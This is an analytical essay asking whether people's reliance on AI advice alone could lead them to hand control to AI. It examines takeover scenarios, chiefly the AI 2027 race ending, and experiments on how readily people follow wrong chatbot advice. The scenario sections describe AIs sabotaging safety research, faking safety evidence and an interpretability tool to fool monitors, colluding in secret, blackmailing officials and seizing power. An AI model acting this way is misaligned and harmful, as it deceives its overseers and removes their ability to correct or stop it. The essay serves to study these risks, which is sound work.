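# Whether reliance on AI advice is enough to make people hand over control

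## The claim, its critics and the terms needed to judge it

An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems, or the few people who steer them, control what happens in a society and nobody else can take that control back. In many accounts of how this might happen, the system copies itself out of its data centre, seizes weapons, or hides its plans until it is too strong to stop. In others, people hand over control without a fight. They build an AI that gives very good advice, get used to following it, and at some point follow its advice to give it more control.

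In such accounts, an adviser is a person or AI system that recommends decisions but has no formal power to take them. A decision-maker is the person or body whose approval a step formally needs, such as a minister, a company board or a parliament. The steps that matter are transfers of power, meaning decisions that give an AI system, or whoever steers it, control that people later find hard to take back. Buying chatbot subscriptions for a ministry is not a transfer of power, but dismissing the staff who could do the work without the chatbot may well be one.

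The strongest version of the claim assumes an adviser that is right far more often than the people it advises, on nearly every subject, with a record that makes this clear to everyone. A decision-maker who goes against it will usually do worse and have to explain why afterwards. Checking the advice takes time and expertise and seldom turns up errors, so people gradually stop doing it. They could not follow the reasoning behind the harder recommendations anyway. Every difficult decision then rests on the adviser's recommendation, and human approval becomes a formality. When the adviser recommends that it take over some task outright, the decision-maker has no particular reason to refuse, because the recommendation comes from the same source with the same excellent record. If this is right, a misaligned AI (one whose aims differ from those its developers or users intend) could gain control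 just by being useful for long enough, without arguing anybody out of their convictions or threatening them.

### Earlier versions of the idea

The idea is much older than the technology. Asimov (1950) ended *I, Robot* with "The Evitable Conflict", a story in which giant computers called the Machines plan the world economy region by region. The Machines only give instructions, which human officials carry out. One official, Ngoma, describes the routine to Stephen Byerley, the head of the world government: "We do what it says." He adds that the Machine is "just a convenience" and that his region could manage without it, though perhaps not as well or as quickly. Ngoma has formal control, the recognised right to decide, but he has never had to find out whether he could really stop following the Machine's instructions. As long as he follows them, the Machine has effective control, the ability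 to determine what in fact happens.

In Asimov's story, however, the Machines do not depend on reliance alone. Byerley points out that a Machine has no means of enforcing obedience, and he suspects that some factory heads and directors who resent being "the Machine's office-boy" are quietly disobeying. The robot expert Susan Calvin tells him that the disobedience he fears is impossible. The Machines have been deliberately making small errors that cost these opponents their positions, and have kept the reason secret. So even in this version, where the Machines mean well, some people refuse their advice, and the Machines deal with them through deliberate errors rather than good advice.

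*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) reproduces a passage on intelligent machines from the 1995 manifesto of Theodore Kaczynski, who killed three people and injured 23 in a bombing campaign against modern technology. Kaczynski expected people to "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that they would have no practical choice but to accept all the machines' decisions. He did not expect people to hand over power voluntarily, or machines to seize it. People would start by letting machines decide because the results were better. Meanwhile, society would grow more complex, until no human could make the decisions that kept it running. The machines would then have effective control, because turning them off "would amount to suicide".

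That argument depends mostly on its last step, which has little to do with trust. People who cannot survive without the machines may thoroughly distrust them and still follow their advice.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave a version closer to the pure claim about advice at a conference on bank capital rules in July 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). When an audience member asked what kept him up at night, he named an adversary misusing superintelligence, an AI that resists being turned off, and a case he found harder to picture, in which the models "kind of accidentally take over the world". He explained the third case through chess. For a short time after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a human and a machine playing together beat either alone, but then the machines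 improved so much that the human "only made it worse". Altman asked what would happen if an American president could find no better course than doing what a future model, ChatGPT-7, advised, without really understanding the advice, or if Altman himself could not improve on the model's decisions about OpenAI and said "I fully hand it over". He said that each such choice might be correct on its own, but that society would still have moved a large part of its decision-making to a system it does not fully understand.

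Only one of Altman's two examples describes a transfer of power. The president who follows a recommendation keeps the office and can ignore the next one, whereas the chief executive has given the job away. An opinion column in The Washington Times (2025) repeated the remark about the president but left out the one about OpenAI, which is the example that involves a transfer. The dispute is about how people get from following advice to handing over control, and Altman's remark does not explain that. The chess comparison does not help much either, because both players agree on what counts as winning, while a good part of a president's work is deciding whose interests come first.

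Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that competition leads people to hand over control. Firms that will not let AI guide their decisions lose ground to firms that do. Managers hand over more because they cannot keep up with the pace of business, people lose the skills they would need to take back command, and stopping the systems becomes as disruptive as shutting off a power grid. Armed forces face the same pressure from their rivals. Control is lost through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions". *Gradual disempowerment*, a guide from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, imagines a corporate board that changes direction against the advice of its AIs and sees the share price plummet because the AIs had the better strategy. (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, use the same term for a wider loss of human influence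 through the economy, culture and the state.) *Superintelligence Strategy* and the 80,000 Hours guide offer arguments and imagined scenes, not actual cases of boards or armies that have handed over control in this way.

### What the critics say

Critics answer that following advice on routine matters does not predict giving up power. A driver who follows a navigation app's directions has not agreed to let the app choose the destination. Routine advice serves an aim the person already has, and the person loses nothing by taking it. Advice to surrender authority is costly advice, meaning that the decision-maker believes following it would harm their own interests, identity or political position. People have good reason to treat such advice with more suspicion, ask somebody else, or ignore it. If they do, a long record of accepting advice about maintenance schedules is very weak evidence about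 whether someone would follow advice to abolish their own department.

Altman supplied some evidence for the critics in the same talk. He said that ChatGPT was a better diagnostician than most doctors, but that he did not want to entrust his medical fate to it with no human doctor involved. He asked whether anyone in the room felt differently, "Even though you know it's better?" Three months later, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), a public interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, he said more generally that people trust other people far more than they trust an AI, "even if they shouldn't". This is one executive's impression, and even if it is right, a patient could insist on a human doctor and still let the AI decide everything, because the doctor could simply read out whatever the AI recommended.

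A sharper objection comes from *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online response to Kulveit and colleagues, which asks why the few dozen people who control the leading states and AI companies would let themselves lose power. If their AI systems are aligned, these people have truthful, extremely capable assistants that can warn them where things are heading. The argument explicitly sets misalignment aside, so it does not cover a misaligned adviser, which could withhold the warning. Even an aligned adviser's warning might be ignored, since governments regularly fail to act on correct advice, as *My response to the alignment / AI representatives proposals*, from the same online debate, observes, citing tariffs and climate change.

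That reply is a problem for both sides. If leaders ignore good advice when it is inconvenient, a truthful warning may not save them, but they may also reject a recommendation to give up their own authority. The two observations are consistent only if leaders take the advice that suits them. In that case, advice leads to a transfer of power when the transfer looks attractive to the person approving it, and the adviser's general record matters much less than the strongest form of the claim requires.

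### Seven ways of describing a yes or a no

Much of the disagreement comes from using "trust" or "dependence" for several different things. The following terms keep them apart.

- Reliance is following advice without checking it independently.
- Dependence is reliance that has become costly to end, because skills, staff or alternatives are gone.
- An override is a decision-maker's choice to act against the advice received.
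- Persuasion is changing what someone believes or wants by argument or appeal, beyond the trust they already place in the adviser.
- Deception is causing a false belief, by lying or by selecting what someone sees.
- Inducement is gaining compliance by offering a benefit.
- Coercion is gaining compliance by force or by threatening to make refusal worse.

Not all use of AI is reliance. The column in The Washington Times reports that Ulf Kristersson, the Swedish prime minister, often consults AI tools for a second opinion and asks them whether his government should think the complete opposite. The columnist treats this as outsourcing part of his decision-making. Under the definition above, it is closer to the opposite of reliance, because a second opinion checks a first one. It would become reliance if he stopped forming a first opinion.

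An energy minister, for example, might be asked to sign an order letting an AI run the national electricity grid. Until now the AI has forecast demand and recommended which power stations to start, and engineers in a control room have decided whether to follow its recommendations. Under the order, the AI would start stations, switch lines and cut off districts during a shortage without anyone confirming each step. It is doubtful that the order transfers power if the control room stays open and the engineers still practise manual operation, because the minister can reverse it the next month, but it does transfer power if it also closes the control room.

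Suppose first that the minister signs the order because the AI's recommendations have been good for years, and commissions no separate review. This is reliance, and the claim depends on cases like it. Ministers will differ in how good a record they want to see. A minister's acceptance threshold is the lowest probability that the transfer is safe at which that minister would approve it. The minister's reasoning still has a gap, because the order concerns what the system does when nobody can reject its decisions, and the record covers only forecasts that engineers could reject.

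Suppose instead that the AI prepares the briefing, describes the successful trials, and omits the one in which it cut power to a hospital. Every sentence in the briefing is true, but it is deceptive because it leaves the minister believing that the system has never done such a thing. To the minister, this feels exactly like the previous case, since a trusted adviser again sends a clear paper for the minister to sign. Reliance makes the deception easy because nobody looks for the missing trial, but reliance and deception are different explanations for the approval. Reliance was enough if the minister would still have signed after reading about the omitted trial. Otherwise, the approval depended on a false belief.

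In a third version, the company behind the system promises to let the minister use its campaign tools at the next election. This is inducement, because the minister signs to win re-election and may privately think the engineering advice is poor. An adviser who truthfully predicts that lower bills will please voters is still only advising, because nobody has offered the minister a benefit in exchange for the signature.

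Finally, the company tells the minister that unless the order goes through, it will withdraw the forecasting system the grid already uses. This is coercion if the ministry could otherwise have expected to keep the system, because the threat makes refusal worse. The threat gets stronger as the grid becomes more dependent on the system. In the first year, the engineers would complain and go back to their old methods. Ten years on, with those engineers retired, withdrawal could mean blackouts, and the minister has little choice. Dependence can also lead the minister to sign without any threat. If the minister signs simply after realising that the country can no longer run its grid unaided, nobody has coerced anyone, and this is the situation Kaczynski described.

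Persuasion is missing from these four versions because the claim is that it is unnecessary. The AI would be using persuasion if it argued the minister out of a belief that elected people should run essential services. Altman moved between the ideas of reliance and persuasion. At the Federal Reserve he spoke of people following a system because it is better than they are. In the interview with Cowen he described the accidental takeover as a model that, without intending anything, "subtly convinces you of something". Cowen replied that as a professor he finds people pretty hard to persuade. That is a fair answer to the persuasion version, but it doesn't address reliance, since the president who follows ChatGPT-7 need not have changed any convictions.

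### Enough for what?

The claim that reliance on AI advice is enough to make people hand over control has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that it is enough for some transfers of power, so that at least one minister or board would sign an order transferring power on the adviser's record alone. The strong reading is that it is enough for every transfer that a takeover needs.

The weak reading is easy to satisfy. Altman told Cowen that it would be "shame on me" if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive, so at least one powerful person looks forward to handing over control. The strong reading requires far more, because a detailed takeover story, such as the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, involves many decisions by people with different interests. Suppose, for illustration, that a takeover needs ten independent approvals and that reliance secures each with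 a probability of 90 per cent. All ten then come through about 35 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent each, they do so about 90 per cent of the time. Small differences in how often people reject advice that requires a sacrifice therefore make a large difference to the chance of a takeover.

Real approvals would not be independent, because decision-makers who consult the same adviser and see the same record will tend to say yes together. This raises the chance that they all approve. An adviser may also be able to get around a refusal by taking the proposal to another ministry or waiting for the next election. Early approvals can also affect later ones. Once the energy minister has closed the control room, a successor who wants to refuse faces blackouts, and may approve out of dependence without trusting the adviser at all. A takeover could succeed in this way even though the strong reading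 is false, with reliance securing the first few approvals and something else securing the rest.

Evidence that people rely heavily on AI for everyday decisions bears on the weak reading. The strong reading depends on the least willing person whose approval the takeover requires. That person may be a general, a judge or a rival head of government, and may never have trusted the AI adviser.

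## Listing the decisions a takeover scenario needs people to make

To find the least willing person in a takeover story, a reader first has to know whose permission the takeover requires. This is often hard to tell because the story goes from "everyone trusts the AI" to "the AI is in charge" within a sentence or two. A reader can list the decisions by finding each point where a refusal by someone with formal control would change events, and noting who decides, what they hear beforehand, what they expect to gain, what kind of influence leads them to agree, and whether they would still agree if they knew everything the narrator knows. If they would, the story needs no deception at that point, but if they would refuse, trust in the adviser was not enough by itself.

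### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (2025) is detailed enough for us to list the decisions it needs people to make. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with the blogger Scott Alexander and three others, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses each of its AI models to build the next. By September 2027 its latest, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human, but it is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at tasks and could not distinguish honest claims from claims that merely looked honest. An older model that monitors Agent-4 finds signs that it is sabotaging safety research. A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the press, and the government sets up an Oversight Committee of officials and company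 leaders, which must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

At this point the story splits into two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, humans stay in charge. In the "race" ending, Agent-4 secretly designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims. Agent-5 gathers power with official permission, and in 2030 the system that replaces it kills nearly everyone. The authors wrote the race ending first, as the one that seemed most plausible to them, but they recommend neither ending. Their most likely year for human-level AI was 2027, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

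These are the main human decisions in the race ending, in order.

| Decision | Who decides | What they hear | What they stand to gain | Influence at work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep using Agent-4 (October 2027) | Oversight Committee, by 6 votes to 4 | Safety researchers warn that it may be misaligned; others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and DeepCent is two months behind | Keeping America's lead | Persuasion by humans, under pressure from the race |
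| Give Agent-5 more autonomy (November 2027) | Oversight Committee and OpenBrain | Impressive prototypes, and safety evidence that Agent-5 has faked | Profits, easier dealings with government, victory over China | Deception, on top of existing trust |
| Turn down a pause treaty (November 2027) | The US President | OpenBrain's leaders ask why America should stop when it is winning | Victory over China | Persuasion by humans who trust Agent-5 |
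| Deploy Agent-5 in the military with humans out of the loop (2028) | US military chiefs; Chinese AIs make the same case in Beijing | The other side is building terrifying weapons, and Agent-5 can match them within months | Protection from attack | Persuasion and inducement; deception, because the two sides' AIs have a secret agreement |
| Create special economic zones, with AI as planner and regulations waived (2028) | US and Chinese governments | The military build-up has to go faster | Weapons, growth, investment and high wages | Reliance, real benefits and fear of the rival |
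| Replace both sides' AIs with Consensus-1 (2029) | US and Chinese governments | The jointly designed successor will want both countries to flourish | An end to the arms race | Deception through a sham treaty, on top of reliance |
| Let Consensus-1 expand into human areas (early 2030) | Governments, in name | The authors give no argument | Trillions of dollars | Inducement and dependence; nobody could enforce a refusal |

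None of the seven decisions depends on reliance alone, and two of the first three hardly involve an AI adviser. Human researchers and executives argue both sides before the October vote, and the chief executive, pretending to be neutral, proposes a compromise of more safety training and closer monitoring. Company leaders talk the President out of the treaty, although China's leader has offered unprecedented concessions and most of the American public favours talks.

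Both steps are believable because they resemble ordinary politics. The first half of the story, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a similar scene in February 2027. The President defers to advisers from the technology industry on whether to nationalise OpenBrain, and they tell him nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs". These advisers are human and have a stake in the answer, and he follows them months before any superintelligence exists.

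Agent-4 may have influenced the October vote behind the scenes. The writer Wei Dai asked why Agent-4, which would surely know it had been caught, does nothing to defend itself in the slowdown ending. In *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, the AI Futures Project's round-up of responses to its scenario, Kokotajlo called this a good objection. He answered that Agent-4 might be excellent at AI research without being good enough at corporate politics to get the result it wants. He added that readers who think it could win by politics should doubt the slowdown ending, because the race ending already shows an AI doing that. The race ending shows this only from November, when Agent-5 takes over. In October, the scenario shows people arguing with people, and the slowdown ending begins with the same committee voting 6–4 the other way, a difference of two members changing sides.

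The treaty offer also shows how differently leaders treat warnings about misalignment. After the memo leaks in October, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. By November, Chinese safety researchers have presented a case that leaves the General Secretary "genuinely scared". He is also three months behind in the race, so a pause would suit him. American researchers have been giving much the same warning since October, but the President, who is ahead, carries on. Both responses are consistent with leaders taking the advice that suits them.

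### When the reliance happens

In AI 2027, senior American officials don't get direct access to Agent-5 until December 2027. Almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day, and AI 2027 expects that losing it would soon feel as disabling as working without a laptop and being abandoned by a best friend. It also calls December "probably the last month" in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their own future. So the first three decisions come before most officials have had the adviser for long.

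The following six months best fit the claim that reliance on advice alone is enough, but AI 2027 covers them quickly. Agent-5 wins more autonomy as it "gradually proves its value" to the administration. By the middle of 2028 it has complete control of OpenBrain's computing power, and the authorities "almost always accept its recommendations". This is reliance, and it may well be the most important transfer of power in the story, since people could probably still have shut Agent-5 down in December. But no scene shows anyone handing over the computers, so the story doesn't help us judge whether a good record would be enough to make someone do it.

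One later approval does rest on accurate information. OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public after a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe, shows that it would always refuse malicious requests. The safety case is true, according to a footnote, but doesn't cover what Agent-5 might do on its own initiative. The energy minister who judges an AI by forecasts that engineers could reject makes the same mistake. No one has to lie to the minister or to the people approving the release, although a full answer about Agent-5 would have stopped its release.

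### What the story adds to reliance

Deception matters most in the November decision to give Agent-5 more autonomy. Agent-5 makes sure that no evidence that would alarm the committee appears. It also builds a fake interpretability tool, which is supposed to show what a model is thinking. The tool gives accurate results in every test case but falsely reports that the model's thoughts are benign, and anyone who suspects a trick sounds like a conspiracy theorist.

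Perhaps the committee would have approved anyway. It had decided a month earlier to carry on, nothing bad had happened since, and China was close behind. But the slowdown ending suggests that the truth would have made a difference. In that ending, researchers question isolated copies of Agent-4 about its past work, and the copies tell contradictory lies. Once OpenBrain's leaders see the evidence, they shut Agent-4 down, even though DeepCent is still close behind. The comparison is imperfect because leaders who have already slowed down are more willing to believe bad news. Both endings are also fiction, so they are evidence only of what the authors think their characters would do.

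Other additions deal with people who do not go along. Agent-5 trades favours, for instance by suggesting to one official that a certain senator might support their agenda if they helped her with something she wants. It would not need this inducement if good advice had already won the senator over. Agent-5 mostly follows the rules, but when it is extremely sure that nobody will catch it, it does something worse, "maybe blackmailing an especially recalcitrant official". The word "maybe" leaves open whether the plot needs coercion at all.

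Most people who refuse to use Agent-5 are called luddites or dinosaurs and lose out to rivals who use it. The Machines in Asimov's story got rid of their opponents in a similar way, by making them lose their positions. In *AI 2027*, ordinary competition pushes the refusers aside, so no one has to change their minds. But this takes time. A judge with life tenure does not lose the job within six months because another judge has a better assistant, and neither does a senator with four years left to serve. The race ending also runs through November 2028 without mentioning that month's presidential election.

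Signing the 2029 treaty goes furthest beyond taking advice. The two countries' AIs propose it as a way out of an arms race that they had urged on their own governments while secretly cooperating with each other. Under international monitoring, America replaces Agent-5 with Consensus-1 on all its chips, and China does something similar. The monitors can confirm the replacement but can't see that Consensus-1 has inherited the aims of two misaligned systems. AI 2027 argues in a side note that such a treaty could work very well between countries that had solved alignment, because neither side would have to trust the other. Signing therefore makes sense given what the governments believe. Their one mistake is to think their own AIs are on their side, and neither would have signed had it known the truth.

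By the time Consensus-1 asks to build where people live, in early 2030, approval is a formality. Everyone knows that the AIs could overpower humanity if they wanted to. In the scenario, leaders have formal control but no effective control, and perform "a charade of doing their job". A few months later, Consensus-1 releases biological weapons in major cities, and drones hunt down the survivors. Nobody approves the killing, but by then nobody could have taken control back, so the takeover depends on the earlier approvals for factories, robots and automated weapons rather than on the killing.

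### Would a typical lobbyist be enough?

Many readers will doubt that any machine could talk so many powerful people into so much. AI 2027 addresses this doubt in a note headed "Superpersuasion". The note is "intentionally not claiming that superintelligent AI can convince any human of anything", and it leaves open whether even a superintelligence could talk a typical person into betraying their country, so the scenario leaves such feats out. Agent-5 instead uses ordinary corporate politics and lobbying. Its advice is better and faster than a human lobbyist's, and many important people already believe that it deserves their trust. They also have voters, jobs and China to worry about. The note ends with the bold claim that the story would make sense as written even if Agent-5 had only the political skill and charisma "of a typical corporate lobbyist".

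Scott Alexander says much the same in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. The AI 2027 team argued over whether to include superhuman persuasion and ended up "weakly predicting" that it is possible. But he thinks so many other things would each be enough to cause the same outcome that little changes if superhuman persuasion turns out to be impossible.

For several of the seven decisions this is plausible. The October vote needs no political skill from an AI, and the President's refusal takes only one remark from people he already listens to. Winning support for the economic zones would not take much charm either. Alexander asks readers to imagine that full automation gives a country growth of 50 per cent a year and half-hearted automation 25 per cent, while China is also approaching superintelligence. If two countries started level, the one that held back would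 have an economy about 30 per cent smaller than its rival's after two years. An average lobbyist could persuade people with that argument if the figures are right, though Alexander is sceptical about how fast automation would go.

The November decision fits the statement less well, because no typical lobbyist could produce a fake scientific instrument that passes every test. Strictly speaking, the statement still holds, since the note limits only Agent-5's political abilities and building the tool is a feat of engineering. But Agent-5 then has to combine a typical lobbyist's political skill with the skill of the world's best engineers and a willingness to commit fraud. Much the same is true of the treaty, where two AIs have to coordinate in secret and get a false design past the experts of two hostile states. The note shows that the plot doesn't require extraordinary persuasion. Readers could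 easily conclude that the plot doesn't require deception either, but the note doesn't show that.

The military decision is also doubtful because it requires generals to give up some of their say over when to use force, which is a large part of what a military command is for. An average lobbyist could point to the other side's weapons, as arms manufacturers always have, but of the seven decisions this is the clearest case of advice that asks people to give up something of their own. The story covers their resistance in half a sentence: the top brass "puts aside their discomfort". A typical lobbyist might manage this in one country, but in the story it has to happen in two. Typical lobbyists also lose more often than Agent-5, which nobody in authority refuses anything important, apart from leaving the old monitoring system in place.

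The election forecaster Nate Silver, who had commented on a draft of the scenario, made a related objection in *Will AI Radically Change the World by 2027?* (2025), an episode of the podcast he hosts with Maria Konnikova, a writer and professional poker player. He said that people are "actually pretty stubborn" and judge a message by who is sending it. He argued that the best response to a chatty poker player is to ignore the talk, and he expected people to do the same with an AI, since they would know that it was an AI and that it was trying to persuade them. Konnikova replied that poker is a special case because everyone at the table knows the others want to deceive them, whereas the best con artists she had met did not seem to be selling anything. She said that an AI could slant a summary of a research report so slightly that the person who asked for it would never notice, and that people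 who have fallen for a con often refuse to admit it.

Konnikova's argument is stronger than Silver's, but it doesn't support the claim that reliance is enough. Silver's objection applies to persuasion, and an official who asks a trusted assistant for a summary is not on guard against persuasion. But a slanted summary is deception, because it works by selecting what the official sees. In response to the podcast, the AI Futures Project said it suspects AI will be good at manipulation, but that its overall forecast "doesn't change if it isn't". That can be right only if manipulation means charm and pressure. If it includes the fake interpretability tool, the November decision becomes doubtful if AI is bad at manipulation.

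Silver's main complaint, though, was that the scenario lacked human beings and politics. That is fair for the seven decisions, which are made by a President, a General Secretary, a committee and some senior military officers, none of whom has a name, a party or a career to protect. If people reject advice because of who they are and whom they answer to, a scenario that identifies them only by job title will make refusals look rarer than they are.

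### Who could have given a second opinion?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, objected that the leading AI in the scenario becomes almost godlike while everyone else's economic and defensive capabilities stay roughly where they were. He set aside the questions of how soon superintelligence arrives and whether it is dangerous by default. Among other defences, he wanted individuals to have their own AI systems, running locally and loyal to them. An official with such a system could check what Agent-5 recommends instead of relying on it.

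Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a set of comments on Buterin's essay, answered that in the race ending no such system exists. Humanity never finds out how to make an AI loyal to anyone. DeepCent's models are misaligned too, and American leaders would not trust a Chinese analyst anyway. As for other American companies, he imagines that the leaders absorb or crush them during 2028, though he concedes that the race ending doesn't really discuss it. That puts further decisions into the story. In the slowdown ending, where the authors do describe a merger, the President has to invoke emergency powers, and the heads of rival companies agree not to fight it in return for concessions, including places in the joint project. Somebody would have to obtain similar consents in the race ending. (A later scenario by the same group, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman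 AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors.)

Buterin also suggested dividing up physical security so that no single AI controls all of it. Kokotajlo agreed that the United States could build up its forces in a way that would be safe even if all of OpenBrain's AIs were misaligned, but gave three reasons why it would not. First, doing so would slow the country down against China. Second, its leaders had decided in late 2027 that the AIs were aligned, and had seen only confirming evidence since. Third, the AIs are "superhuman at politics, persuasion, etc." and would lobby for the outcome they want. The third reason relies on superhuman persuasion, which the note on superpersuasion says the story does not need. That is consistent if the first two reasons are enough, but the second depends on evidence that the AIs have shaped.

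The most capable source of a second opinion in the story is DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI. It works out what Agent-5 is doing and could warn Beijing, but it makes a deal with Agent-5 instead. Under Kokotajlo's comments, the researcher Tom Davidson asked why misaligned AIs should side with each other rather than with some group of humans. He argued that a single defector could expose all the others, and that humans can back their promises with legal institutions, while promises from an AI planning to break the law are less reliable. Lukas Finnveden replied that people probably would not offer an AI a large enough share of future resources, and that at some level of capability they could no longer judge which AI was telling the truth. If Davidson is right, the 2029 treaty might fall through before anyone signs it.

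Davidson also proposed a simple check on whether an adviser is holding back. People would ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, have human experts draw up their own 50, and see whether the AI had missed any very good ones. Kokotajlo doubted that this would settle anything. He said outsiders could list reforms that would stop OpenAI from concentrating power and find that OpenAI was doing few or none of them, but people still wouldn't agree that the company was up to no good. Finnveden objected that OpenBrain's staff have far more power over their own AIs than a few campaigners have over OpenAI, so if all of OpenBrain wanted the defences, the pressure would have a real effect. Kokotajlo accepted this. He had been imagining a company whose leaders trust Agent-5 while a few junior employees are afraid of it. His defence of the later steps therefore assumes that the leaders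 have already decided to trust Agent-5. In the story, they do so in the autumn of 2027, influenced first by quick fixes that hide the warning signs and then by a tool that Agent-5 has rigged.

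## Measuring how readily people follow AI advice when they have no reason to resist

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's leaders come to trust Agent-5 within weeks. Participants in recent experiments trusted an AI adviser sooner than that. Most followed its answer on the first question, before it had any track record, and many kept following it when it was wrong. They were solving puzzles or talking about their own problems, and their only reason to reject the advice was that they wanted a good answer. If people rely on AI advice at all, we would expect them to do so under these conditions.

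### Following a chatbot that is wrong half the time

A test of reliance needs an adviser that is sometimes wrong, because people who agree with correct advice may have worked out the answer themselves. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, built such an adviser for three experiments with a total of 1,372 people. Each person answered seven questions designed to tempt people into a particular mistake. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

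Participants with access to AI had a chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4o beside the question and were free to ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, held in a laboratory with 359 people, those with the chatbot consulted it on just over half the questions. When they did, they followed 93 per cent of its right answers and 80 per cent of its wrong ones. They were also more confident than people working alone (77 against 65 on a scale of 0 to 100), although about half the answers the chatbot gave them were wrong.

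The 80 per cent figure overstates the chatbot's influence. People working alone got only 46 per cent of the questions right, so many of those who "followed" a wrong answer would have made the same mistake unaided. A better measure is how far accuracy fell when the chatbot was set to be wrong, from 46 to 32 per cent, or about 14 points. That fall is an average over all the questions, including the 47 per cent on which people never opened the chat. If the chatbot had no effect on those, the whole fall comes from the other 53 per cent, and bad advice led people to lose about 27 right answers for every 100 questions they asked about. The same calculation for correct advice gives a gain of about 46 per 100. A loss of 27 in 100 is still large for a chatbot with no track record, but it is only about a third of the 80 per cent figure.

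Shaw and Nave call this behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, which is close to reliance. However, they recorded people's answers but not whether people had checked them, so someone who worked through the bat-and-ball question and still got 10 cents would count as having surrendered.

People also varied widely in how much they relied on the AI. In the second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants opened the chat once or never, and they got much the same results as people with no chatbot. Participants who said they trusted AI followed wrong answers more often. In the first experiment, those who did well on a short reasoning test followed them less often. Since a takeover needs the approval of the least willing person with a say, the people who never opened the chat matter out of proportion to their number.

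The third experiment tested whether people would be more careful if they had a reason to be. About half of its 450 participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight after each question whether they were right. They rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent in the group without payment or feedback. They also followed correct advice slightly more often than the other group (92 against 88 per cent), so they had not become suspicious of all the chatbot's advice.

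This supports the critics, since a very small payment and some feedback on results doubled the rate at which people rejected bad advice. But people in the paid group still followed most of the wrong answers. On the one question they had to answer without the chatbot, 64 per cent were right, but they got only 46 per cent right when the chatbot was set to be wrong. Because the same people received both the payment and the feedback, the experiment can't show which made them more careful.

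### What a good record adds

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback alone, without paying participants for correct answers. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics and probability, and said how sure they were of each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, an AI in most of the experiments, for up to five minutes each.

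The first four discussions established the adviser's track record. It argued for the right answer every time with some participants, half the time with others, and never with others. On the fifth question, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers counted how many participants switched to its answer. The first three experiments had these results on the fifth question.

| Fifth question | Did people learn the right answer after each discussion? | Adviser always right before | Adviser right half the time | Adviser always wrong before |
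|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% switched | 80% | 61% |
| One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the participant had right and was sure about | Yes | 67% | Not tested | 21% |
| One the participant had right and was sure about | No | 38% | Not tested | 48% |

In the last two rows the adviser always argued for a wrong answer, whatever its record. The difference between 38 and 48 per cent is small enough to be chance, so in both experiments the adviser's record had no detectable effect unless people received feedback. Without feedback, an adviser that had been wrong four times out of four was not detectably less persuasive than one that had been right every time.

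During those first four discussions, people who received no feedback were less likely to accept a false answer than a true one when they already had a firm view. But they didn't conclude that the adviser was unreliable, and on the fifth question they listened to it as before. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to dismiss the adviser.

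Feedback helped only somewhat. People who had just seen the adviser get four questions wrong still switched to its answer 61 per cent of the time when they were unsure. The researchers estimated that chance alone would produce a rate of about 40 per cent. The same people rated their likelihood of following the adviser's advice in real life at only 2.5 out of 7.

Feedback can also make people easier to mislead. In the third experiment, people who had seen the adviser proved right four times let it talk them out of a correct answer 67 per cent of the time, although they had been 95 per cent sure of that answer on average. Among people who got no feedback on an adviser with the same record, the figure was 38 per cent. These figures are rough, because each group had only about 50 people. Feedback had shown people that the adviser was reliable, so they were more likely to trust it when it argued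 for something false. Feedback therefore protects people against an adviser that is bad from the start, but leaves them more exposed to one that gives good advice until the question that matters, which is probably what a misaligned AI seeking control would do.

Persuasion and deception contributed to this result along with reliance. The adviser argued its case, and when the AI defended a wrong answer it made false statements in 94 per cent of the conversations. The third experiment also included people who got no argument, only a single line giving the AI's answer, which they could judge only by its record and their own knowledge. With feedback, 25 per cent of them switched after four right answers and 6 per cent after four wrong ones. A good record alone therefore led about a quarter of people to abandon something they knew, and conversation raised that share to two-thirds.

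This is a problem for the claim that people don't need to be persuaded. Its defenders can reply that four correct answers are a very short record compared with years of excellent advice, and that the instructions described the line as a hint from an "experimental" AI, which gave people little reason to trust it. Even so, reasons seem to matter. *Tailored to you* (2026), a paper on personalised chatbots, cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when the AI justified it badly. An adviser whose reasoning is too difficult for anyone to follow would have to win people over without a justification they could understand.

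### Comparing the AI with a human adviser

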